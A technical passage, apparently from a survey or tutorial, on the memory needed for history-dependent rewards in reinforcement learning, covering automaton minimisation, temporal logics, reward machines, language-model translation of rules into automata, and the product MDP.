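A limit on episode length makes every objective trackable, even rule 2. If an episode lasts at most 12 steps, the gap stays between −12 and +12, so a memory with 25 states can store it.

Rule 2 can be tracked with 13 states instead of 25. A gap of 7 takes at least seven steps to build up, which leaves at most five to close it, so the counts cannot become equal again. The server can therefore use a counter that stops at −6 and +6, which has 13 states. Once the true gap has passed either limit, the counter may no longer match it, but the counter needs at least six more steps to return to 0, and the episode ends before then. No smaller memory works, because there are 13 histories in which one customer gets up to six doughnuts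 and the other gets none, and a continuation of at most six letters separates any two of them.

The argument uses an explicit list of histories because a length limit makes classes harder to count. Within 12 steps, no continuation separates seven doughnuts for A from six for A, or from six for B. But six more doughnuts for B separate six for A from six for B. So "no continuation separates them" is no longer an equivalence relation, and there may be several ways to merge histories.

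The size of the smallest memory depends heavily on the objective. For rule 2, it grows in proportion to the length of the episode. Suppose instead that $U$ is 1 only if the second half of a 12-step episode repeats the first half exactly. There are $2^6 = 64$ possible first halves. A second half that repeats one of them gives $U = 1$ after that first half but not after any other, so the memory must distinguish all of them and needs at least 64 states. With 100 steps, it needs at least $2^{50}$, or about a quadrillion.

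*Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) criticises earlier work on fairness over time for offering no computationally viable method when episodes are long. It proposes discounting past allocations and shows that the resulting memory stays bounded however long the episode lasts. Discounting changes the objective, since a doughnut from long ago now matters less than a recent one. A bounded memory can also still take infinitely many values. If each doughnut counts for half as much after every step, A's discounted total stays below 2, but after $n$ doughnuts in a row it is $2 - 2^{1-n}$, which is different for every $n$. An exact table would need infinitely many entries, so a finite memory has to round the total.

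### Merging states by partition refinement

A working automaton is often larger than necessary. Partition refinement finds the smallest one without checking infinitely many continuations. Edward Moore's version first groups states by their output, then repeatedly splits any group whose states move to different groups on the same letter. According to *Minimization of automata* (Berstel, Boasson and colleagues, 2010), two states stay together in round $h + 1$ if they were together in round $h$ and, for every letter, their next states were also together in round $h$.

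Suppose a designer builds an eight-state machine for rule 1. It has a separate starting state for when nobody has had a doughnut, one state for each of the five permitted gaps, and two failure states that record whether A or B got too far ahead. From the starting state, $a$ leads to +1 and $b$ to −1, just as from gap 0.

| Round | Groups |
|---|---|
| 0 | {start, −2, −1, 0, +1, +2}, {A too far ahead, B too far ahead} |
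| 1 | {start, −1, 0, +1}, {−2}, {+2}, {A too far ahead, B too far ahead} |
| 2 | {start, 0}, {−1}, {+1}, {−2}, {+2}, {A too far ahead, B too far ahead} |
| 3 | no change |

Round 0 separates accepting from rejecting states. In round 1, +2 leaves the large group because the letter $a$ leads it to failure, and −2 leaves because $b$ leads it there. In round 2, +1 and −1 also split off, because $a$ leads +1 into the new group {+2} and $b$ leads −1 into {−2}. The starting state and gap 0 have the same next states, and the two failure states each lead only to themselves, so no later round can split either pair. Merging each group into one state gives the six-state machine.

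After round $h$, two states are in the same group exactly when no continuation of up to $h$ letters separates them. This matches the table of separating continuations for rule 1, where one letter separates +1 from +2, but separating 0 from +1 takes two. Once a round changes nothing, no later round will change anything. *On the Average Complexity of Moore's State Minimization Algorithm* (2009) gives the known limit of $n - 2$ rounds of splitting for a DFA with $n$ states. Here the limit is six rounds, but two were enough.

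For objectives with more than two values, only the starting partition changes. For the graded version of rule 1 (0, −1, −2 or −10), round 0 separates gap 0, gaps of size 1, gaps of size 2 and failure, and one round of splitting finishes the partition. It is best to delete unreachable states before starting, since they may make up almost all of a product of several automata.

Minimisation takes little computation compared with most of what follows it. With $n$ states and $k$ letters, each round of Moore's method takes time proportional to $kn$, so the total can grow with $n^2$ in the worst case. John Hopcroft's algorithm reduces this to $kn \log n$, which Berstel and colleagues describe as the best known in general. It saves time by using one group at a time to split the others, and when a group splits, it often has to process only the smaller part again. Moore's method is usually much faster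 than its worst case, and its average running time over all automata of a given size grows only as $n \log \log n$.

Because the smallest automaton is unique, we can also use minimisation to check whether two descriptions of a rule agree. If two people have each written an automaton for the same fairness policy, they can minimise both and compare the results. The minimised automata are identical, apart from the names of their states, exactly when the original automata accept the same histories.

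Minimisation cannot help when a rule really has many classes. For the rule "the tenth doughnut went to A", the server counts to ten and stores the answer, which takes 12 states. For "the tenth-latest doughnut went to A", the server must remember who got each of the last ten doughnuts, because each will be the tenth-latest at some point. That takes $2^{10} = 1024$ states, and every pair of them is separable. Berstel and colleagues use mirror-image languages like these to show that reading a simple pattern backwards can require an exponentially larger DFA.

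### Memory that the visible state makes unnecessary

The smallest automaton can compute $U$ from its own state alone, but an agent also sees the current state of the environment. Its memory therefore only has to distinguish histories that end in the same environment state. In the queue, for example, rule 2 needs no memory because the customer in front shows whether the counts are equal.

How small the memory can be depends on what the update rule reads. Suppose a shop is open or closed at each step, changing at random, and $U$ is 1 if the shop has reopened an even number of times. If the update rule can read both the old and new state, it needs only one bit, which it flips whenever the shop goes from closed to open. The memory uses the same two symbols whether the shop is open or closed.

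Two memory states are not enough under the definition of Alamdari and colleagues, because their update function does not read the old environment state. Suppose that a history ending in "open" and one ending in "closed" leave the memory in the same state. After the same next observation, they again share a memory state and now also an environment state, so their values must agree. If the shop is open at that step, the number of reopenings goes up by one in the second history only. If it is closed, neither number changes. The values therefore differ after "open" if the two numbers had the same parity before the step, and after "closed" if they did not. So the two histories cannot share a memory state, and the memory needs four states, two for each state of the shop. Whether the memory has two states or four, there are four reachable pairs of environment state and memory state. Reusing symbols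 makes the memory smaller but not the decision problem that the agent has to solve.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Markovization via Stable Quotients in Holonomy-Cover Decision Processes*, prove a general result of this kind for one class of partially observed processes, in which the full state consists of a visible observation and a hidden mode. The observation changes in a Markov way that doesn't depend on the mode, and each visible transition applies a fixed permutation to the mode. Rewards can depend on the mode, so two histories that end in the same observation may lead to different rewards. If the agent knows the initial mode, it can in principle work out the current one from the visible history.

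Zhang and colleagues use partition refinement to find which modes must be distinguished at each observation. For each observation, they first group modes that give the same reward for every action, then split a group whenever some possible transition leads two of its modes into different groups. With $n$ modes, this stops after at most $n - 1$ strict refinements per observation. The observation and the current group together form a Markov state, and no coarser grouping preserves both the rewards and the transitions between groups.

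The number of memory symbols needed to track the groups exactly is the largest number of groups at any one observation, not the sum over all observations. At least this many are needed because different groups at the same observation need different symbols. This many are enough because we can number the groups at each observation 1, 2, 3 and so on, reusing the same numbers across observations. The update must then take the old observation as an input, since the stored number identifies a group only when combined with that observation. The same proof works for value-regular objectives in a fully visible environment if we replace the groups with classes of continuation-equivalent histories that end in the same state.

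The result assumes that the agent knows its initial group. If it doesn't, it generally has to maintain a probability for each group. Tracking the groups can also take more memory than acting well requires. Zhang and colleagues show that if the agent can reach every group at an observation and no two of those groups share an optimal action, an optimal controller needs as many symbols as there are groups at that observation.

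The main check of the compression uses ChainCover, an artificial environment. The agent moves along a chain of seven observations to a query, where it earns a reward by naming the right one of three hidden classes, and then reaches a terminal observation. The hidden mode combines the class with a second variable, which has eight values and never affects the reward. The nine observations and 24 modes give 216 raw states. Refinement reduced these to 25, with three at each of the eight non-terminal observations and one at the end. The optimal values stayed the same, and each of the 24 possible ways to merge one more pair of classes at a non-terminal observation made either the rewards or the transitions inconsistent. Since the designers built the irrelevant variable into the environment, the result confirms that the method works but gives little evidence of how far natural problems would shrink.

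A second environment, LoopGuess, shows how the choice of memory affects learning. The agent passes through two kinds of loop, each of which rearranges three hidden classes in its own way, and finally has to name the current class. The order of the loops matters. Zhang and colleagues trained the same learning algorithm with different memories:

| Memory | Memory states at the final decision | Success rate |
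|---|---|---|
| Number of loops of each kind | about 267 | 54% |
| Complete sequence of loops | about 1,005 | 69% |
| Full hidden mode | 48 | 100% |
| Current class | 3 | 100% |

The loop counts merge histories that need different answers, so the agent that used them did no better than chance on pairs of histories with equal counts but different classes. The complete sequence contains all the necessary information, but it has so many possible values that the agent that used it saw too few examples of each. The agent with three states had an advantage because it first used a diagnostic tool, which could repeatedly restore and probe a hidden state, to estimate how each loop rearranges the classes. Without such a tool, recorded experience may not be enough to identify the classes.

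### Memory derived from preferences

The test assumes that someone can state $U$. Economists often start from a person's preferences instead, and must work out which parts of the past affect those preferences. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, derives the coarsest suitable memory from axioms about choice. In that paper, a history consists of past environment states and amounts consumed, and a plan specifies future consumption depending on which states occur.

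Haskell treats two histories as equivalent if they meet three conditions:

- they end in the same environment state;
- the person is indifferent between following any given plan after one history and following the same plan after the other;
- they remain equivalent after any common next step.

The classes of this relation form the memory, which is updated each period. For example, if satisfaction depends only on how today's consumption compares with yesterday's, the memory only has to hold yesterday's amount. Haskell proves that any other memory that supports the same step-by-step evaluation of plans must also distinguish histories in different classes, provided that it contains only states some history can reach.

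The derivation needs six axioms. Preferences must be complete and transitive, vary continuously, and agree with the utilities assigned to finished histories. They must be consistent over time, so the person doesn't now reject a plan they would prefer in every possible next state. More consumption now must be better if later utilities stay the same, and the ranking of risky futures must not depend on current consumption. Haskell also assumes a richness condition: for every risky future, there is an equally good one, available with the same current consumption, whose utility is the same in every next state.

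These assumptions are demanding, partly because the axioms concern comparisons between different pasts. A person must be able to say whether a plan is better after a traumatic history than after a happy one. Ordinary choices don't reveal this, since people choose between plans after the one history they have had. The comparisons can also make the memory larger than decisions require. If a person would rank all plans the same way after two histories but get more satisfaction from each plan after one of them, the histories belong to different classes.

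A finite horizon guarantees a finite memory in the doughnut shop, but not in Haskell's case. Consumption can be any amount between zero and a maximum, so there are infinitely many histories after one step, and possibly infinitely many classes. The state space is continuous and well-behaved, not a finite table. Planning on it with a Bellman equation also requires that the amounts a person can consume depend only on the environment state and the memory, and vary continuously with them. If two histories lead to the same preferences but leave the person with different amounts of money to spend, the state must also include the money.

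## Building the automaton from a written rule

The test for continuation-equivalence starts from an exact function $U$, but a designer usually starts from a sentence, such as "deliver coffee after a request, without crossing the wet floor in between". The designer must use judgement to choose which events the automaton reads, and then to write the rule in a notation that software can automatically translate into an automaton.

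### Choosing the events

The designer first chooses the events the labels will contain. If the state is a camera image, nobody can write a rule about individual states, but a rule about events such as "got wood" or "used factory" is easy to write. Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, in *LTL and Beyond* (2019), let the labelling function read the old state as well as the action and the new state, which matters for events that involve a change. For example, in the shop that opens and closes at random, two memory states and the label "reopened" are enough to track whether the number of reopenings is even.

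Two letters may share a label only if they are interchangeable, meaning that replacing one with the other anywhere in any history never changes $U$. If all letters that share a label are interchangeable, histories with the same sequence of labels have the same value, because we can turn one history into the other a letter at a time. Otherwise, some two histories have the same sequence of labels but different values, and no automaton that reads only the labels can give the correct value for both, however many states it has.

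Suppose the till in the doughnut shop records "served" no matter who gets the doughnut. That record is enough for a rule about whole dozens, but not for rule 1 (the size of the gap has never exceeded 2). Rule 1 gives $aba$ the value 1 and $aaa$ the value 0, but the till records "served, served, served" for both. Similarly, *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) describes a task in which the agent has to reach a red triangle, then a green object, then a blue object that isn't a triangle. Labels that give only colours are not enough, because they don't distinguish a blue circle from a blue triangle.

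Labels that are too fine do less harm than labels that are too coarse. Each extra event doubles the number of possible labels, so $k$ events give up to $2^k$ labels. Designers avoid listing them all by writing conditions on the automaton's arrows, such as "coffee and not wet floor", that each cover many labels.

### One rule in four notations

For the coffee rule, let $r$ mean that someone requests coffee, $w$ that the robot steps on the wet floor, $d$ that it delivers coffee, and $n$ that none of these happens. To keep the alphabet to four letters, assume that no two events happen in the same time step. The written rule is ambiguous on two points, so assume also that each request can earn a reward for only one delivery, and that a new request makes up for an earlier step on the wet floor. A delivery then earns a reward of 1 if someone has requested coffee since the previous delivery or wet-floor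 step, whichever came later (or since the start, if there was neither).

Each of these expressions describes the histories that earn the reward at their last step:

- Regular expression: $(r \mid w \mid d \mid n)^*\, r\, (r \mid n)^*\, d$
- LTLf: $\Diamond\bigl(r \wedge \bigcirc((\neg w \wedge \neg d)\ \mathcal{U}\ (d \wedge \mathit{last}))\bigr)$
- LDLf: $\langle \mathit{true}^*;\, r;\, (\neg w \wedge \neg d)^*;\, d \rangle\, \mathit{end}$
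- Past-tense logic: $d \wedge \text{previously}\bigl((\neg w \wedge \neg d)\ \text{since}\ r\bigr)$

A regular expression is the easiest notation to read when a rule describes one pattern in a fixed order. But Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018) point out in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards* that regular expressions have no direct way to write "and" or "not". Adding a second condition can mean rewriting the whole expression.

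LTLf is linear temporal logic on finite traces, that is, on histories that end. Here $\Diamond$ means "now or at some later step", $\bigcirc$ "at the next step", $\mathcal{U}$ "until", and *last* holds only at the final step. Conditions combine easily. For "collect wood and iron in any order, and use the factory afterwards", Camacho and colleagues write

$$\Diamond(\mathit{wood} \wedge \Diamond\,\mathit{factory}) \wedge \Diamond(\mathit{iron} \wedge \Diamond\,\mathit{factory}).$$

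Even if this allows a separate visit to the factory for each material, the visit after the later material comes after both. LTLf cannot count in cycles, so it cannot express every regular language. For example, a three-state automaton can check the rule "the gap is divisible by 3", but no LTLf formula can express it.

LDLf (linear dynamic logic on finite traces) removes this limit by allowing regular expressions inside formulas. The formula $\langle \rho \rangle \varphi$ means that some stretch of the history starting at the current step matches $\rho$, and that $\varphi$ holds where that stretch ends. LDLf expresses exactly the regular languages, and its formulas can be much shorter than equivalent LTLf formulas. In an example from Brafman and colleagues, a physician repeatedly checks a patient ($a$) and updates the record ($b$), uploading the records ($c$) from time to time and always at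 the end. In LDLf this is $\langle ((a;b)^*;c)^* \rangle \mathit{end}$, while their LTLf version has five clauses.

A formula in the past-tense logic of Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove translates directly into a memory. For the coffee rule, the memory is one bit recording whether "no wet floor or delivery since a request" holds. A request sets the bit to 1, a wet-floor step or a delivery sets it to 0, and anything else leaves it unchanged. A delivery earns the reward if the bit was 1 just before it. In general, one bit for each temporal operator is enough, because the old bits and the new label determine the new bits.

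Drawing the automaton by hand works best when a rule tracks a quantity that takes few values, such as the gap in rule 1. Each state then has a clear meaning, but it is easy to forget an arrow.

With any of these notations, the designer must decide whether the agent receives the reward once or repeatedly. If $g$ is a goal, $\langle \neg g^*; g \rangle \mathit{end}$ gives the reward only when $g$ first holds, while $\langle \mathit{true}^*; g; \mathit{true}^* \rangle \mathit{end}$ gives it at that step and every later one. Camacho and colleagues had to add a clause to their formula for bringing coffee to an office so that the agent couldn't receive the reward twice.

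### From the expression to a reward machine

A nondeterministic finite automaton (NFA) can have several next states for the same letter, or none. It accepts a string if at least one path through it ends in an accepting state. For the coffee rule, three states are enough:

```
0 (start):      any letter → 0;  r → 1 as well
1:              r, n → 1;  d → 2
2 (accepting):  no arrows out
```

The subset construction turns this into a DFA by keeping track of every state the NFA could be in. It starts from {0} and adds new sets as they appear:

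| Set of NFA states | on $r$ | on $w$ | on $d$ | on $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {0} | {0, 1} | {0} | {0} | {0} |
| {0, 1} | {0, 1} | {0} | {0, 2} | {0, 1} |
| {0, 2} | {0, 1} | {0} | {0} | {0} |

Only these three of the eight subsets of NFA states are reachable. Of the three, only {0, 2} is accepting, because it contains state 2. The DFA is already minimal, because acceptance distinguishes {0, 2} from the other two states and the letter $d$ distinguishes those two from each other.

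Putting the reward on the transitions saves one more state. The rows for {0} and {0, 2} are identical, and the two sets differ only in whether a delivery has just earned the reward. Once the arrow into {0, 2} carries the reward, they can merge:

```
no open request:  r → open request;  w, d, n → no open request
open request:     r, n → open request;  w → no open request;
                  d → no open request, reward 1
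```

This is the same one-bit memory that the past-tense formula gave. Software usually builds it in more steps. Thompson's construction, a standard translation from regular expressions to NFAs, uses two states for every letter, choice and repetition in the expression.

| Stage | NFA drawn by hand | Thompson's construction |
|---|---|---|
| NFA | 3 | 28 |
| DFA from the subset construction | 3 | 8 |
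| Smallest DFA | 3 | 3 |
| Smallest machine with rewards on transitions | 2 | 2 |

For LDLf, Brafman and colleagues use an algorithm whose NFA states are sets of formulas that the rest of the history must satisfy. For the coffee rule, the algorithm starts with the complete formula. After a request, the remaining formula may be the complete formula again, if a later request is the one that counts, or $\langle (\neg w \wedge \neg d)^*; d \rangle \mathit{end}$, if this request counts. After a delivery, the second formula leaves only *end*, which holds if the history stops there. These three formulas correspond to states 0, 1 and 2. A planner can carry out the subset construction one step at a time as it explores, so it builds only the sets it reaches.

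### How large the automaton can get

The subset construction can produce a DFA exponentially larger than the NFA. For "the tenth-latest doughnut went to A", the expression $(a \mid b)^* a (a \mid b)^9$ has an NFA with 11 states, one that loops on every letter and ten that count off the last ten letters. The subset construction turns this NFA into a DFA with 1024 states, the fewest possible. In general, "the $n$-th letter from the end is $a$" takes $n + 1$ NFA states and $2^n$ DFA states, which is more than a billion DFA states for $n = 30$.

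Temporal logic can be worse, because the NFA may already be exponentially larger than the formula. De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues give an example in *Temporal Logic Monitoring Rewards via Transducers*, where an agent performs sequences of actions and later, on command, must repeat any earlier sequence of length $n$. With two possible actions there are $2^n$ such sequences. The machine must store the set of sequences the agent has performed, and there are $2^{2^n}$ possible sets. For $n = 5$ that is about 4.3 billion, although the LTLf formula's length grows only as $n^2$.

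| Rule of length $n$ written as | NFA, worst case | DFA, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Regular expression | proportional to $n$ | exponential |
| LTLf or LDLf | exponential | double exponential |
| Past-tense logic | not needed | exponential |

Camacho and colleagues give a double-exponential bound for past-tense logic, but storing one bit per temporal operator improves this to a single exponential, so a formula with $k$ operators needs at most $2^k$ memory states. By this bound, a past-tense formula for the repetition rule must still have roughly $2^n$ operators. Brafman and colleagues note that in most cases the DFA is small enough to use.

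### Combining several rewarded rules

No single notation suits every rule, and writing a separate learning algorithm for each notation would be wasteful. Camacho and colleagues therefore propose reward machines as a common format to translate into. The source languages include LTLf, LDLf, past-tense logic, regular expressions, and parts of TLA+ (a language for specifying concurrent systems) and Golog (an agent programming language). They translate each formula into a DFA and combine the DFAs in parallel, adding up the rewards as Brafman and colleagues do. A designer can write one rule as a regular expression and another in past-tense logic, and any algorithm for reward machines can use the result.

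Brafman and colleagues prove that if every DFA in this construction is minimal, no two states of the product are equivalent. A designer can therefore add a rule later by attaching one more minimal DFA, without reworking the others. The product can still contain unreachable states, as it does for the two DFAs for rule 1. The result also assumes that the product must track which formulas hold, not just the total reward.

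De Giacomo and colleagues show that, if only the total reward matters, adding up the rewards before minimising never gives a larger machine. In one family of examples, the saving grows factorially with the number of formulas, although this count includes combinations that no history reaches. As a simple case, an ordinary Markov reward for a robot with 400 state-action pairs could be written as one formula per pair, which gives 400 DFAs with two states each. Their product has $2^{400}$ combinations, of which 401 are reachable. The merged machine, with rewards on its transitions, has one state. However, changing a single rule means merging and minimising again.

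De Giacomo and colleagues also use the DFA, without adding states, to give different rewards depending on whether a formula is temporarily or permanently true or false. A formula is permanently true if every state reachable from the current one is accepting, and permanently false if none is. In a grid world where the agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff, the agent can receive −1 per step while the formula "no cliff until the goal" is undecided, +1 once it is permanently true, and −100 once it is permanently false.

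### Rules translated by language models

Language models can now write the formula or the automaton. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 5,900 English sentences based on 1,475 temporal-logic formulas over infinite runs. Software checked whether each translation was logically equivalent to the original formula. With no examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 translated 67.7% correctly and GPT-5.5 62.8%. Accuracy fell as the formulas became longer or more deeply nested and as their automata became larger. The formulas were random and had up to 80 symbols, so many were harder than the rules people usually write. Some of the difficulty also came from the English sentences. The researchers inspected the sentences that no model had translated correctly and rewrote 29% of all the paraphrases, which raised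 average success by about ten percentage points.

Work on engineering requirements shows the kinds of mistakes that occur in translation. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o translated "unless" in an aerospace requirement as a plain negation and left out the "until" that the rule needed. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a formula that looked like a correct "if this happens, respond with that" pattern but was true in the wrong cases. Sometimes no translation is possible, as with a requirement that *LTLGuard* (2026) quotes from an older benchmark, which includes the words "if is exceeds, it allow two timestamps to recover".

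Other systems translate a sentence directly into an automaton. In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the reward machine, the code for its labelling function and a description of each state. A second model criticises the draft over several rounds, and a person can step in. On 1,000 grid-world tasks, larger models were more reliable. Mistral-Small was better at writing a valid machine than at writing correct labelling code, so the two need separate checks. Another language model assigned the scores, which is weaker evidence than a formal comparison with a known correct machine.

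*LANTERN* (Alinejad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of a translation that adds a requirement to the original sentence. The task is to "collect key and shield", then open a chest for a sword, and finally defeat a dragon. The model's DFA requires the key before the shield, which is the intended order in the benchmark but isn't stated in the sentence. A DFA that allowed either order would need one more state, for an agent that has only the shield. *LANTERN* reports faster learning but not how often the generated automata were correct.

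*RM-VLM* has the most direct test of generated reward machines. The model Gemma-4-31B wrote machines for 12 tasks, ten times each, and the researchers compared them with machines written by experts. In the first set-up, the model received the experts' list of events and wrote a separate machine for each independent sub-goal, and software combined the machines. In the second, it wrote a single machine for the whole task. In the third, it wrote separate machines but also had to choose the events itself.

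| Task | Separate machines | Single machine | Separate machines, own events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and the window | 10/10 | 0/10 | 8/10 |
| Close both, then lock both | 10/10 | 0/10 | 10/10 |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 10/10 | 0/10 | 10/10 |
| Pick up six objects in order of colour | 10/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 |
| Pick up three balls in order, never a box | 10/10 | 9/10 | 10/10 |
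| Pick up a ball, a box, then another ball | 10/10 | 10/10 | 9/10 |
| Six other tasks | 60/60 | 60/60 | 60/60 |
| Total | 120/120 | 87/120 | 114/120 |

The single machine failed every time on three tasks whose sub-goals could happen in several orders. It has to represent every order, which the parallel construction does automatically. When the model chose its own events, all six failures were malformed machines, such as ones with two next states for the same label. The success rates are much higher than those of Bayat and colleagues, but these tasks are short and their machines are small. *RM-VLM* also reports that trained agents succeeded in 53% to 100% of episodes, depending on the task, but they used the experts' machines, so these figures don't measure how well the generated machines work.

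### Checking the finished automaton

The most useful check is a list of short histories, with the right reward for each, that the person who wants the rule draws up before seeing the automaton. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) provides example histories of this kind with its benchmark sentences. For the coffee rule, the list might be:

| History | Reward at the last step | What it checks |
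|---|---|---|
| $d$ | 0 | no request |
| $rnd$ | 1 | the ordinary case |
| $rwd$ | 0 | wet floor in between |
| $wrd$ | 1 | wet floor before the request |
| $rwrd$ | 1 | new request after the wet floor |
| $rdd$ | 0 | second delivery for one request |
| $rrdd$ | 0 | two requests, then two deliveries |

Suppose a designer forgets to exclude deliveries between the request and the final delivery, and writes $(r \mid w \mid d \mid n)^* r (r \mid d \mid n)^* d$. This expression passes the first five tests but wrongly rewards the second delivery in $rdd$ and $rrdd$. The rule's owner may also reconsider the rule after seeing $rrdd$. If two requests should allow two rewarded deliveries, the machine has to count open requests, and no finite memory is enough unless their number is limited.

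Given two versions of the automaton, perhaps from two people or two notations, a program can run them in parallel and search for a reachable pair of states where their rewards differ. For the correct and faulty coffee rules, both machines start with no open request, and $r$ opens one in both. The letter $d$ closes the request only in the correct machine, so a second $d$ earns 0 there and 1 in the faulty machine. The search returns this history, $rdd$, which a person can judge, whereas comparing minimal automata would show only that the rules differ.

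Testing all histories up to a large enough length also works. Two DFAs with $m$ and $n$ states that accept different languages must differ on some string of at most $m + n - 2$ letters. This follows from the limit on rounds in Moore's algorithm, applied to both DFAs together. *RM-VLM* compares accepting sequences of up to 15 labels. A full comparison up to that length is conclusive if the two DFAs have at most 17 states in total.

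These methods compare one formal version with another, and both may misrepresent the original sentence. Bayat and colleagues therefore translate the model's formula back into English with fixed grammatical rules and ask the user to approve it before the system builds a controller. Because the rules are fixed, any mistake in the formula also appears in the English, though a deeply nested formula produces a sentence that is hard to read.

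A designer can find some faults without a second version of the automaton. For every state and every possible label, exactly one arrow should apply. If one arrow out of a state requires "red" and another requires "triangle", a red triangle satisfies both, and the machine is not deterministic. A search from the starting state shows which states are unreachable. These are safe to delete, but if the designer drew one for a purpose, an arrow is probably missing or leads to the wrong state.

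Another useful check is to look for states from which the agent can no longer earn any reward. Rule 1 has such a state by design, but the coffee rule shouldn't have one. Some dead ends appear only when the automaton runs together with its environment. In the DFA from *LANTERN*, suppose the labels record the moment of picking something up, and the agent takes the only shield before the key. The DFA then needs the label "shield" to advance, but no action in the dungeon can produce it because the agent already has the shield. The automaton looks correct on its own because it still has an arrow for "shield".

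## Solving the enlarged decision problem

Given a correct automaton, the agent can plan or learn over pairs of environment state and memory state, which form an ordinary MDP called the product MDP. An optimal policy for the product MDP is also optimal for the original history-dependent problem, provided that the agent's score is a sum of rewards, possibly discounted, and each reward depends only on a transition of the product MDP.

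### The product MDP

The augmented process from the equivalence theorem has the pairs $(s, m)$ as its states. Adding a reward turns it into the product MDP. A step to $(s', m')$ earns $u(s', m')$, the value of $U$ at that pair. The actions and discount factor are the same as in the original problem. With a reward machine, the machine's output replaces $u$. Standard algorithms then apply unchanged, as *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) notes.

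The product MDP preserves the original problem because the memory is a function of the history. Take any history $h_t = s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t$. Starting from $m_{\text{init}}$ and applying $\mu$ at each step gives exactly one memory state for each position, so $h_t$ has exactly one counterpart $h'_t = (s_0, m_0), a_0, \dots, (s_t, m_t)$. Deleting the memory states turns $h'_t$ back into $h_t$. Policies correspond in the same way. A policy $\pi$ that chooses actions from $h_t$ becomes a policy $\pi'$ that makes the same choices from $h'_t$, and the reverse. Under $\pi$, the history $h_t$ has probability

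$$\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid h_i)\, P(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i),$$

and $h'_t$ has the same probability under $\pi'$, because every factor is the same. The rewards also agree, since $u(s_i, m_i) = U(h_i)$. So $\pi$ and $\pi'$ have the same expected discounted return.

The product MDP has finitely many states, a Markov reward and a discount factor below 1, so it has an optimal policy that depends only on the current pair $(s, m)$. Every history-dependent policy for the original problem has a counterpart in the product MDP with the same return, so none can achieve a higher return than this policy. To use the policy, the agent updates $m$ after each step and looks up the action for $(s, m)$. Bacchus and colleagues proved in 1996 that an optimal policy for the product MDP yields an optimal policy for the original problem, and Brafman and colleagues rely on that result for their products of several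 automata.

The graded version of rule 1 is small enough to solve by hand. The shop has one environment state and the memory has six, so there are six unknowns. The reward after each doughnut is 0, −1 or −2 for a gap of size 0, 1 or 2, and −10 after failure. Let $\gamma = 0.9$. From gap 0, the next gap always has size 1. From there, the best move is back to 0. This gives

$$v(0) = -1 + 0.9\,v(1), \qquad v(1) = 0 + 0.9\,v(0),$$

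so $v(0) = -1/0.19 \approx -5.26$.

| Memory state | Value | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| gap 0 | −5.26 | serve either customer |
| gap of size 1 | −4.74 | serve the customer who is behind |
| gap of size 2 | −5.26 | serve the customer who is behind |
| failure | −100 | no action helps |

### How the values must combine

The proof assumed that the score is a discounted sum of the values of $U$. Alamdari and colleagues allow many other ways of scoring, some of which need more memory even when $U$ is Markov. One is to score a history by its worst moment. Suppose the graded rule applies, A is one doughnut ahead and B is away from the counter. The server can give the next doughnut to A, which widens the gap to 2, or throw it away for a small penalty. If the gap has already been 2, serving A does not lower the score further. If it has never exceeded 1, serving A lowers the score from −1 to −2.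 The best action therefore differs between these two histories, although the environment state and the current gap are the same.

The memory must therefore also store the running minimum. Let $k_t$ be the lowest value so far, updated by $k_{t+1} = \min(k_t, u(s_{t+1}, m_{t+1}))$, and let the reward at each step be $k_{t+1} - k_t$. In an episode of fixed length without discounting, these rewards add up to the final minimum minus the starting value. With discounting they don't, because a late drop would lower the return less than an early one. If $U$ has $v$ values, the memory grows by a factor of at most $v$. For the graded rule, that allows $6 \times 4 = 24$ combinations, of which only ten are reachable.

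Alamdari and colleagues call a fairness objective "reward-like" if it meets three conditions. Their function $U$ returns a vector with one entry per person, such as the number of doughnuts that person has had.

- A function $W$ turns the vector at each step into a single number before anything is combined over time.
- The score is the discounted sum of these numbers.
- The number $W(U)$ is Markov, perhaps after memory augmentation.

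The reward is then simply $W(U)$, and the product MDP applies.

Some reasonable ideas of fairness fail the condition about $W$, such as the idea that a period in which A was ahead makes up for one in which A was behind. To score this, Alamdari and colleagues add up over time how far each person's count is above or below the average, square each person's total, and negate the sum of the squares. In the two-customer shop, $abba$ puts A ahead after one doughnut and behind after three, so both totals are 0 and the score is 0, the best possible. $abab$ puts A ahead both times, so the totals are 1 and −1 and the score is −2. The size of the gap goes 1, 0, 1, 0 in both histories, so a number computed at each step that treats the customers alike takes the same values in both. The memory would also have to hold the running totals, which can grow without limit.

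For assessment at intervals, Alamdari and colleagues add a filter $B$, a function of the history that is 1 when an assessment is due and 0 otherwise, and use $W(U) \cdot B$ as the reward. If an assessment is due every $n$ steps, a counter that cycles from 0 to $n - 1$ makes $B$ Markov. With the graded rule and an assessment every 12 steps, the memory has $6 \times 12 = 72$ combinations. Only 42 are reachable, because before failure the gap and the number of doughnuts served are either both even or both odd. If an assessment is due after every dozen doughnuts served, and some doughnuts go to waste, the counter must count doughnuts served rather than steps.

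The version with a filter assumes a finite episode and no discounting. Omitting the discount avoids a mismatch, because a discount on assessments multiplies the $k$-th one by $\gamma^{k-1}$, while an MDP discounts by the number of steps. A per-step discount factor of $\gamma^{1/n}$ fixes the mismatch if assessments come every $n$ steps, but no constant factor does if they come at irregular times. In a finite episode, the best action can also depend on how many steps remain, so the policy may need to keep track of time.

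### Replaying a step from other memory states

If the agent knows $P$, it can solve the Bellman equation for the product MDP directly. Otherwise it has to learn from experience. Q-learning keeps an estimate $Q(x, a)$, for each product state $x$ and action $a$, of the discounted return from taking $a$ and then acting optimally. After a step from $x$ to $x'$ with reward $r$, it moves the estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards

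$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(x', a').$$

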